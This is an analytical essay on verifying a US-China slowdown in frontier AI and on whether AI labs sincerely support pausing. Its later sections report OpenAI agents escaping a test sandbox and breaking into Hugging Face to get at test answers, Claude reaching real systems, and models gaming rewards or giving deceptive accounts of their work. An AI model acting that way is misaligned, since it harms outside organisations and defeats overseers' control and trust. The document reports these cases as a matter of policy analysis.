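### Computing that nobody declares

Hidden chips are a problem for all three designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that, as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, inspectors would first lose the ability to find chips already hidden, but could probably still monitor declared buildings and follow new chips from the factory. Satellites reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings.

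Public records leave the location and ownership of many advanced AI chips unknown. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million such chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to a company, but it identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

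Governments could do much better than researchers using public sources. They can demand sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and search premises. They would also have few suppliers to examine, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But a government hiding its own chips would not want to use these powers well, and foreign inspectors would have to work without its cooperation.

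Plan A's defenders reply that inspectors don't have to find everything. They calculate that a secret project using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement, while the open projects kept moving ahead of it. That share of Epoch's count is about 300,000 chips, nearly 19,000 times what MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep outside a declared building. Scher and colleagues deny that a small share is safe, because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

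The two plans disagree mostly about what a hidden project could do. If it has to make its own discoveries and is always short of computing power, Plan A's tolerance looks reasonable. If it can steal a leading model or find a much better training method, 300,000 chips could be far too many.

### Progress that needs few chips

Researchers can look for better training methods with very little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had worked out around half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

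Such discoveries would make the caps steadily less useful. On past trends, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 after three years and about 40 after five, too few for satellites to detect. A single invention can also bring more than a year's reduction at once. One estimate in the MIRI paper is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Even Astral Codex Ten grants that a deal without trust becomes impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model.

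Scher replies that many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and that testing them at full size takes enough chips to attract attention. Researchers are also easier to track than ideas, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, including resident auditors, AI systems that review code, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

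These checks would probably work well against companies and individual researchers. They would be weaker against a government that ordered the research itself, since it could treat whistleblowing as treason and choose scientists who were unlikely to talk. MIRI's draft offers asylum to informants and their families, which might help a little. Automation is a further problem because a government can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, and the copies have no conscience to appeal to or family to protect. Inspecting AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people, but inspectors have to find the systems first.

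MIRI's draft would ban the most dangerous research. Plan A would instead have everyone publish their AI research, which would prevent any lab from gaining a private advantage and simplify auditing, but a secret project could also use the published work. Neither approach seems likely to last for many decades, and each year of AI progress before an agreement begins would make both harder.

### Inspectors as spies

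An inspector who can read a lab's code can also pass its ideas to their own country. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. Choussat and Khoja think companies overestimate how much they have to lose. Staff move between labs and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. Even if a country raced at full speed, its secrets would soon reach its rival.

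That may well be true of today's labs, but better security could change it. Inspectors could also learn how to do damage. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country withdrew access, the other could slow that country's progress by corrupting its training data or attacking its chips. Inspectors who had spent a year inside the lab would be well prepared to help with both.

Engineers are working on ways to check a data centre without reading what is in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, describes a device that would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world. It would record all traffic in and out and compute a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The operator would declare what its machines had done. If inspectors questioned a job, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched the recorded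 codes.

Inspectors can catch a large fraud by checking a small sample. If 1 per cent of the declared jobs were false, and inspectors could recognise a false one when they checked it, they would find at least one in a random sample of 300 about 95 per cent of the time. However, the checks would have to be fairly detailed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post on a similar system, warns that totals such as the amount of computing used for training would not be enough to rule out secret development.

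Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the equipment at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the data centre costs. Recording traffic between machines inside the building is harder. According to Cankaya in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, specialists had mostly agreed on a basic version of the whole system by 2026 but were still finishing the technical papers. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judged that checks on data centres could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

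The inspection methods that would reveal little are unfinished, so for now inspectors would have to use the one that is ready, which reveals a great deal. This matters more to Washington than to Beijing, because the United States has the better models and would give away more if both countries opened their labs.

### False alarms

Inspectors can also be wrong about a party that has kept its word. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use about as much electricity as a large data centre, and MIRI's researchers suggest visiting smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. Research is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project thinks most work at AI companies will mix safety with improvements in ability, and that regulators will struggle to separate the two. An honest lab could look guilty because a foreign auditor misunderstood an experiment.

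Suppose there is a chance *f* that a false alarm destroys an agreement both sides are keeping, after which both race. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 × (1 − *f*) + 1 × *f*, or 3 − 2*f*. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cheating is still worth 4 − 3*d*, so restraint is the better choice only if *d* is above (1 + 2*f*)/3. If *f* is 20 per cent, the minimum *d* rises from 33 to about 47 per cent. If the chance that a false alarm ends the agreement is 5 per cent each year, the chance that one ends it within ten years is about 40 per cent.

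The obvious remedy is to investigate before reacting, which protects an honest party but also gives a cheat more time. Under MIRI's draft, an accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and the accuser could then ask for an inspection. In those five days, 10,000 hidden chips could complete four banned training runs.

At declared sites, the operator can switch off the disputed chips until inspectors are satisfied, so a mistake leaves some chips idle for a time instead of ending the agreement. This does not help if the accusation concerns a building that the accused says does not exist.

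### Letting the inspectors in

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A's checks still depend on trust. Each government would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. It would also have to believe that its rival wouldn't use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but gives that state no reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or relative power change.

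Some of this trust is avoidable. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run separate verification efforts and both receive everything the technical body learns, so neither would have to rely on a neutral agency's judgement. Each could also check the first declarations against its own intelligence. If either government refuses to admit inspectors, the other learns something useful before giving up much.

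Friedman's point about staying in is harder to answer. Inspection can make up for a party's willingness to lie, but the party must still prefer a verified tie to an open race. China might prefer the tie because it is behind, which Astral Codex Ten gives as one reason to expect Beijing to agree. The United States would be giving up a lead, and if its government expected to win and saw little danger in winning, it would have no reason to accept even perfect inspection, however honest Beijing was.

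The first months would also need more trust than the later years, because inspectors would still be finding chips and installing equipment. MIRI's timetable allows 100 days to register clusters of more than 100 chips and two years for the smallest clusters it covers. If inspectors had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat in that period, each side in the prisoner's dilemma would need to think the other more likely than not to comply. The AI Futures Project says that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. That would make cheating much harder from the start, but at enormous cost to both economies. Governments could reduce that cost by building and testing the monitoring equipment now, and neither would have to slow down first.

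## The case that trust has to be built in steps

Inspections could make up for a lack of trust once they were running, but two governments that distrust each other would first have to agree to them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that such an agreement requires a minimum level of trust between the major powers, and that world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would discuss limits on AI only after "a gradual process of confidence-building" had restored some trust.

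People who favour inspection may also think trust has to be built in steps. The plan that accompanies MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for the United States and China to set up secure channels, exchange information and make voluntary commitments before negotiating any cap on training. The dispute is about how much these early steps can achieve and how long they would take.

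### How a small step could reveal intentions

The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known version of the idea in 1962, for the United States and the Soviet Union. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a series of small concessions and makes the first on schedule, whether or not its rival has promised anything. It then invites the rival to respond with a concession of its own choosing. Each step has to be easy for the rival to check, and small enough that the government could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. If the rival responds with a concession, the next step is larger. If the rival exploits the concession, the government retaliates to about the same degree and can try again later.

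A step toward cooperation reassures a suspicious government only if a party planning to cheat would not take it. Kydd found that such steps are possible when trustworthy states will take larger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will.

Expense alone does not make a gesture convincing. Suppose a sincere government has the payoffs of the assurance game and a cheat has those of the prisoner's dilemma. If an expensive gesture persuades the rival to hold back instead of racing, the sincere government's payoff rises from 1 to 3 and the cheat's rises from 1 to 4, so the cheat has more reason to make the gesture. A cheat would, however, dislike a step that makes it give up a chance to exploit its rival.

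Splitting the bargain into two rounds can create such a step. The first round covers a share *s* of the stakes, and the second covers the rest, after each government has seen what the other did in the first. Suppose each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is sincere, which would be too low for either to show restraint if there were only one round.

Compared with racing from the start, a sincere government that holds back in the first round gains 2 − *s* if its rival is sincere and loses *s* if its rival is a cheat. Its average gain is 0.4 × (2 − *s*) − 0.6 × *s*, or 0.8 − *s*, so it should hold back if the first round carries less than 80 per cent of the stakes. A cheat might also hold back in the first round to cheat in the second. This gains it 3 − 4*s* against a sincere rival and loses it *s* against another cheat. Its average gain is 1.2 − 2.2*s*, so it will pretend to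 be sincere if the first round carries less than about 55 per cent of the stakes.

A first step worth between 55 and 80 per cent of the stakes would show which governments were sincere. A smaller step would not, because cheats would take it too. With steps of the right size, two sincere governments could reach full restraint from a starting trust of about 17 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent they would otherwise need.

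A very large final prize mostly removes this benefit. If cheating in the second round brings gains at a rate of 20 instead of 4, a cheat will pretend to be sincere in the first round unless that round carries at least 88 per cent of the stakes. A sincere government with 40 per cent trust would not risk that much. It would need to start with about 45 per cent trust, so the extra round would hardly help.

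Political scientists have long argued over whether a state can give up enough to convince others of its good faith without taking too great a risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe the two sides. Offensive realists think states must assume the worst of each other, while their critics think well-meaning states can always find a way to signal their good faith safely enough. In the example, either side can be right, depending on how much the governments trust each other at the start and how much one would gain by cheating successfully.

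### Four ways to pay for a promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would keep a related promise, not to use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They sort the possible signals by when each would burden the sender.

A government bears a sunk cost immediately and an instalment cost later, whatever it goes on to do. Neither would reveal that a government expected to gain a decisive advantage, because such a government would willingly bear the cost to keep its rivals calm until then. A third method, tying hands, penalises the government only if it breaks its word. For example, a president might make a public pledge and risk punishment by voters and allies for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so seemed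 to benefit the country. Allies' anger might also matter little to a state that had just become overwhelmingly powerful.

The fourth kind, a reducible cost, is one the government can recover by behaving well. It might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it cheated. Patell and Guest consider this among the more promising methods, but governments have little experience with it, and the deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh the gain from cheating.

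They also point out that a costly step is weaker evidence of how a later president would behave, or how the same president would behave with far more power. Their conclusions are less bleak when a rival is unsure whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. A modest increase in the rival's confidence might then be enough to keep it from doing something drastic. The same should hold for a mutual slowdown, where the gain from cheating is also uncertain.

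### What the proposed steps would cost

The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September 2026 talks. The first was an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings, and later that month the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. The others were a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, a working group with a date for its next meeting, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

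Barnett suggests that the governments also tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their labs' internal systems have become. Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two countries build their best models together. These proposals differ greatly in what a government planning to cheat would lose by agreeing to them.

| Step | Main cost to the sender | What a cheat would lose |
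|---|---|---|
| Hotline, working group or joint statement | Officials' time and some criticism at home | Almost nothing |
| Shared definition of a serious threat | Less room to dismiss a danger later | A little |
| Candid briefing on an AI accident | Embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble for the company | A little |
| Publishing safety research | Some commercial secrets | A little |
| Declaring data centres and internal capabilities | Revealing military targets and the true size of a lead | A good deal, if it wants to hide some of them |
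| Joint laboratory | Talent, investment and control over the best models | Most of its advantage, unless it keeps a better lab in secret |

Four of the Center's five proposals belong in the first two rows, so Beijing and Washington could accept all four and learn very little about each other's honesty. Declaring their data centres would be a better test, because satellites can find the largest ones. Each government could then check part of the other's list, and a false entry would do lasting damage.

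MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to avoid most of the painful subjects, including export controls on chips, Chinese access to the best American models and pressure on China to restrict its open models. That would probably make the meetings calmer, but concessions on these subjects are the ones that either government would find hard to fake.

They would answer that the talks should not be a trade. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls a "parallel" approach, in which each country improves its own safety practices for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. They cite the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both said that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither leader made this conditional on the other's agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise thinks it matters far more that both countries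 get better at safety than that they agree to do the same things.

This is a good argument for talking, but it weakens the claim that talking builds trust. If a government would have taken a step anyway, the step shows that it understands its own interests, but not that it would keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

### Showing China the evidence

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks Americans could influence China by being candid. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying the way to do it is "just to honestly show what we're observing" and what Americans are doing about it. Her example is the July incident in which OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Toner (2026) called it a turning point. The Center for American Progress wants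 American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on the incident and take questions.

Such a briefing would reveal only a little about whether Washington keeps its word. It would mainly affect how dangerous Chinese leaders believe AI to be, which could matter more. If they came to think a Chinese lab might lose control in the same way, they would find winning the race less attractive, and a prisoner's dilemma might become an assurance game.

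The first Chinese reactions were mixed, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. Some commentators quickly presented the incident as another case of dangerous American AI, and noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model in its response. Others asked how Chinese organisations should prepare for similar threats. American openness could therefore strengthen the belief that only American labs need restraining, unless the briefing explains why the failure could happen elsewhere. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote, warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that transparency can conflict with security.

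Publishing safety research is easier to defend, because it could help even if nobody reciprocated. The Center for American Progress argues that Chinese developers who read American work on alignment and control would be less likely to build a system that escapes, and might put the methods into open models that people use worldwide. The argument is persuasive for research that only makes systems easier to control. But much safety work also makes models more useful, so American labs would have to decide which papers to hold back. If they held back many, China might reasonably see that as a sign of bad faith.

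### Scientists and other unofficial channels

Scientists can discuss some of this before their governments are ready to. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and the West. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants called for red lines on AI development, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) suggests that the group could next discuss how to use AI systems to improve safety.

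Scientists can't commit their governments, and they risk fairly little by signing a statement, but they can find out whether the two sides mean the same thing by "safety". *Promising Topics* found that Chinese tests of AI models focused less than American ones on abilities that threaten national security, and more on politically sensitive content. A treaty that required "safety testing" without defining it could leave each government convinced that the other was evading the requirement.

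Such meetings can also survive bad relations. R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, told Brookings (2026) that a "mutual anxiety" about the technology seemed to unite the two countries. Companies offer another route. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI firms signed safety commitments that closely resembled the ones mostly Western firms had made in Seoul that May. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) thought companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. Similar wording is only a start, since a voluntary promise is easy for a company to keep until it has to delay a product to do so.

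At a Brookings discussion on 6 October 2026, speakers proposed similarly modest beginnings for the official talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which the governments would first discuss a few worrying incidents, perhaps using only public information, and add more over time. Chan thought the official track mattered because Chinese participants need approval from the top. Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on building test environments that models cannot escape. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, preferred to begin with standards and guidelines. Lewis said arms control was not yet a suitable framework, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

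*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quoted no expert from a Chinese institution. It is therefore better evidence of what American specialists think Beijing might accept than of what Beijing would accept.

### A joint laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, think ordinary promises would fail because either country could share an inferior model while secretly building a better one. They propose a joint laboratory that would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, hire the best researchers from both countries and pool the two governments' AI investments. It would train a single base model and adapt it separately for American and Chinese use. The countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a shared model is of little use to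 a country that can run far fewer copies.

As long as the joint lab was the best in the world, neither country would need to fear that the other was ahead. Goldstein and Salib also expect the lab to take more care not to lose control of its AI, because it would have no close rival to beat. They do not propose slowing AI development, and they call AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because it would mean giving up enormous civilian benefits. But a lab without a close rival could choose to slow down, which today's labs say they cannot do alone.

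Under this plan, a government could still send some of its best researchers to the joint lab and keep others, with some undeclared chips, for a national project that also benefited from the joint lab's discoveries. To rule this out, each country would need much of the inspection that the lab was supposed to make unnecessary. The plan would also affect the two countries very unequally. The United States would give up its lead in models and much of its advantage in computing power, so its participation would be strong evidence of good faith. China would gain in both areas, so its participation would be much weaker evidence. A joint lab makes more sense after a long period of cooperation than as a way to begin one.

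### Talks as a way to stall

American sceptics worry that China would use a dialogue to win concessions or delay American action, and some think talks could backfire. Semafor found that even supporters of talks were wary of trusting Beijing. The 2024 meeting in Geneva gives the sceptics some evidence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The meeting achieved little. Carnegie thinks the United States should again reject any deal that offers chips in return for safety promises.

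The mismatch doesn't show that China was stalling, because a government that saw the chip controls as the main threat to its security would have sent the same delegation. Stalling would also gain China little while American labs kept training. It would become more attractive if Washington postponed new export controls to protect the talks, and the simplest way to guard against that is to decide on export controls separately from the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say Washington can meanwhile use the talks to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing would also learn about America's.

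### Whether there is time

The slowness of this approach is a more serious objection. Two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks. Training methods would keep improving during such delays. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given training job falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the highest rate, a job that needed 10,000 chips would need only three after two years. A government could therefore spend those years earning trust and end up with an agreement that nobody could check.

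Some of the losses would also be permanent. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so if a lab trained a dangerous model during the talks, a later agreement would have to cover every machine able to run it. Barnett doubts that anyone could recognise the point of no return in advance.

Fear might bring governments to an agreement faster than a series of concessions could. Barnett notes that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other, and thinks leaders might do the same for AI if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. However, American and Chinese officials have barely begun negotiating on AI, while American and Soviet officials had been negotiating limits on nuclear weapons for about two decades when they signed the first START treaty in 1991.

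The governments could save time by choosing first steps that also prepare for inspection. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection methods. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to break each other's designs for monitoring data centres, using machines that hold nothing secret. These tests would reveal little about either government's intentions, but they could shorten the one or two years that Plan A allows for preparing the equipment.

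## Whether the AI companies mean what they say

In the summer of 2026 the leading American labs began to say that they would accept a slowdown if their rivals did. A company would have had equally good reasons to say this whether or not it meant it. The labs' actions over the following months, when their own models gave them reason to stop, are better evidence of their intentions.

### The statements

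On 4 June, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, but it did not ask anyone to stop immediately. It thought a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would judge. Anthropic wrote that if a way to check existed and other labs near the frontier verifiably slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

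The word "expect" makes this a forecast of the company's own behaviour, so Anthropic could carry on without strictly breaking a promise. It did commit to research on verification and to talks with policymakers and other labs, but didn't say how capable AI would have to become before a pause should start.

OpenAI took a similar position within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

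In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July, AI company employees wrote that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control. They said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed how little it demands. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, propose a limit on training, or make any promises about their own work.

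Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the statement, as did Meta's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The most obvious absence was xAI, Elon Musk's lab. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each of three companies with the number of staff it had on LinkedIn.

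| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn's totals presumably include sales staff and others who don't build models, and more people signed later. The 90 per cent of Anthropic's employees who didn't sign on the first day didn't necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the statement by then. The difference between companies is more interesting, although it was probably easier to sign at Anthropic, where the chief executive had already signed.

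### The accusation of bad faith

The most detailed case against Anthropic comes from China, in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In late May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it confidentially filed to list its shares, and three days later it published its warning. The Fudan researchers argue that the same figures, such as Claude writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code, served both to alarm the public and to tell investors that the company was ahead.

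On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers see this as inconsistent with the company's appeal, and add that it expressed only a vague willingness to slow its own work. They also note that Amodei did not sign the 2023 call for a six-month pause. They suggest that he began to support the idea of a pause when Anthropic had reached its highest valuation and most needed a good story for the stock market.

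American critics had made similar charges. David Sacks alleged that Anthropic wanted government protection from cheaper open models, and that this was why it compared AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it. Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", which he likened to exaggerating a danger and then selling the remedy. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the company was "hyping its capabilities to investors". Another analyst, Holger Mueller, wondered whether it wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead or to slow its rivals and gain room for itself.

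The charge of inconsistency is the weakest part of the case against Anthropic's sincerity. Anthropic had said that it would slow down if others verifiably did, and nobody else had, so the June releases broke no commitment. They do show that Anthropic had not yet given up anything for its appeal. The timing of the share listing is suspicious, but it fits both a company that invented a danger to impress investors and one that believed in the danger and also benefited from talking about it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing its own listing, so the same doubt applies to both companies.

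Sacks's charge has more substance, because a pause would preserve the leaders' position and audits burden small companies more. Willison (2026) reported a statement in which Anthropic wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models. But Amodei also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would hurt the Chinese labs that undercut Anthropic's prices. A company can sincerely believe in a policy that serves its interests, but rivals would still be sensible to judge each proposal by how it would affect them.

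Altman's accusation became much less convincing when OpenAI adopted nearly the same position. The July break-in doesn't seem to explain the change, because the memo with Pachocki came out more than a month earlier. Altman may have come to share Anthropic's fears by then, or he may have decided the marketing was worth copying.

Other critics doubt the danger more than the companies' motives. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the June report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned programmers working faster under human supervision, which is far from AI that improves itself. By contrast, Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, complained that the signatories of the July statement had played down a real chance of human extinction by writing of "emerging risks" and "security measures". Companies that wanted only to frighten the public would probably have chosen stronger words, though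 they might also have worried about frightening investors.

### What the signatories reply

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed the statement because he agrees with it. He knows some of the other signatories and believes they are sincere. He suspects that people who look for hidden motives are partly afraid of what it would mean if the signatories were telling the truth. He answers the objection that China would never cooperate by saying that Beijing has the same interest in keeping control of AI, and that both sides would need ways to check on each other.

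Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Their colleague Jason Wolfe wanted American labs to start by disclosing more about their training runs and the models they use internally. His proposal would burden OpenAI whatever China did, so it's a somewhat better sign of sincerity than a request for international tools.

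*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names. It is hard to believe that all of them were repeating a marketing line, particularly since some of the anonymous ones presumably thought that signing openly could hurt them. Their sincerity makes it more likely that a lab that broke a pacing agreement would face objections and leaks from its own staff. It is weaker evidence of what the lab's leaders would do, because most of the signatories don't decide when their company trains or releases a model.

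### The July break-in and the pauses

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. According to Nolan, the models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the scoring worked.

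Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own tests, and had already reported it to law enforcement when OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. OpenAI's disclosure was not entirely voluntary, because Hugging Face held much of the evidence. Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary. OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems after an outside tester mistakenly left the internet connected.

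Both companies then stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give the details, except for OpenAI's September pause, which came later.

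| Company | What it paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | Restarted case by case under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
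| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

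These pauses delayed the companies' work and took up staff and computing power. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. Anthropic had accepted delays earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

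But a lab with no interest in mutual restraint would have done much of this anyway. A model that cheats in training is a worse product, and one that breaks into other companies' systems could get the lab sued. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where a lab puts safety ahead of speed in its own work, from pacing across the field, which needs industry and government to coordinate. All these pauses were within a company. They show that the labs will stop to fix a fault in their own systems, but are weaker evidence of whether they would stop when those systems seemed to be working.

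The pauses also weaken the claim that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. Altman said OpenAI believed the whole field would have to coordinate but "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to DIGIT. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work for weeks and stayed at the frontier. A year-long pause would be different, but the labs have not said how long a delay they could bear.

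OpenAI made a more expensive decision in late September, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its work, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). The timing was awkward because the company's annual developer conference was about to begin. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers would not have liked a deceptive assistant. The wait for a successor was also short, and by mid-November Epoch AI was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's best model.

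### Promises the labs have revised

Both companies had made firmer promises before 2026. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make its safeguards adequate in time. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued.

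Anthropic gave the same reasoning in June, and it may well be right. The change still matters to a rival deciding whether to rely on the company. Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise when keeping it began to look burdensome, and it could also give up a conditional promise once the condition is met.

Yet in the same month Anthropic kept a different commitment, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic said the resulting restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The Fudan researchers regard the dispute as part of the company's brand-building, but few companies would risk that much revenue for publicity. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes keeps its word when doing so could lose it money, but not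 that it wants AI development to slow down.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous they are. At the highest level, "critical", OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls, according to Nolan. Since April 2025 the framework had also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

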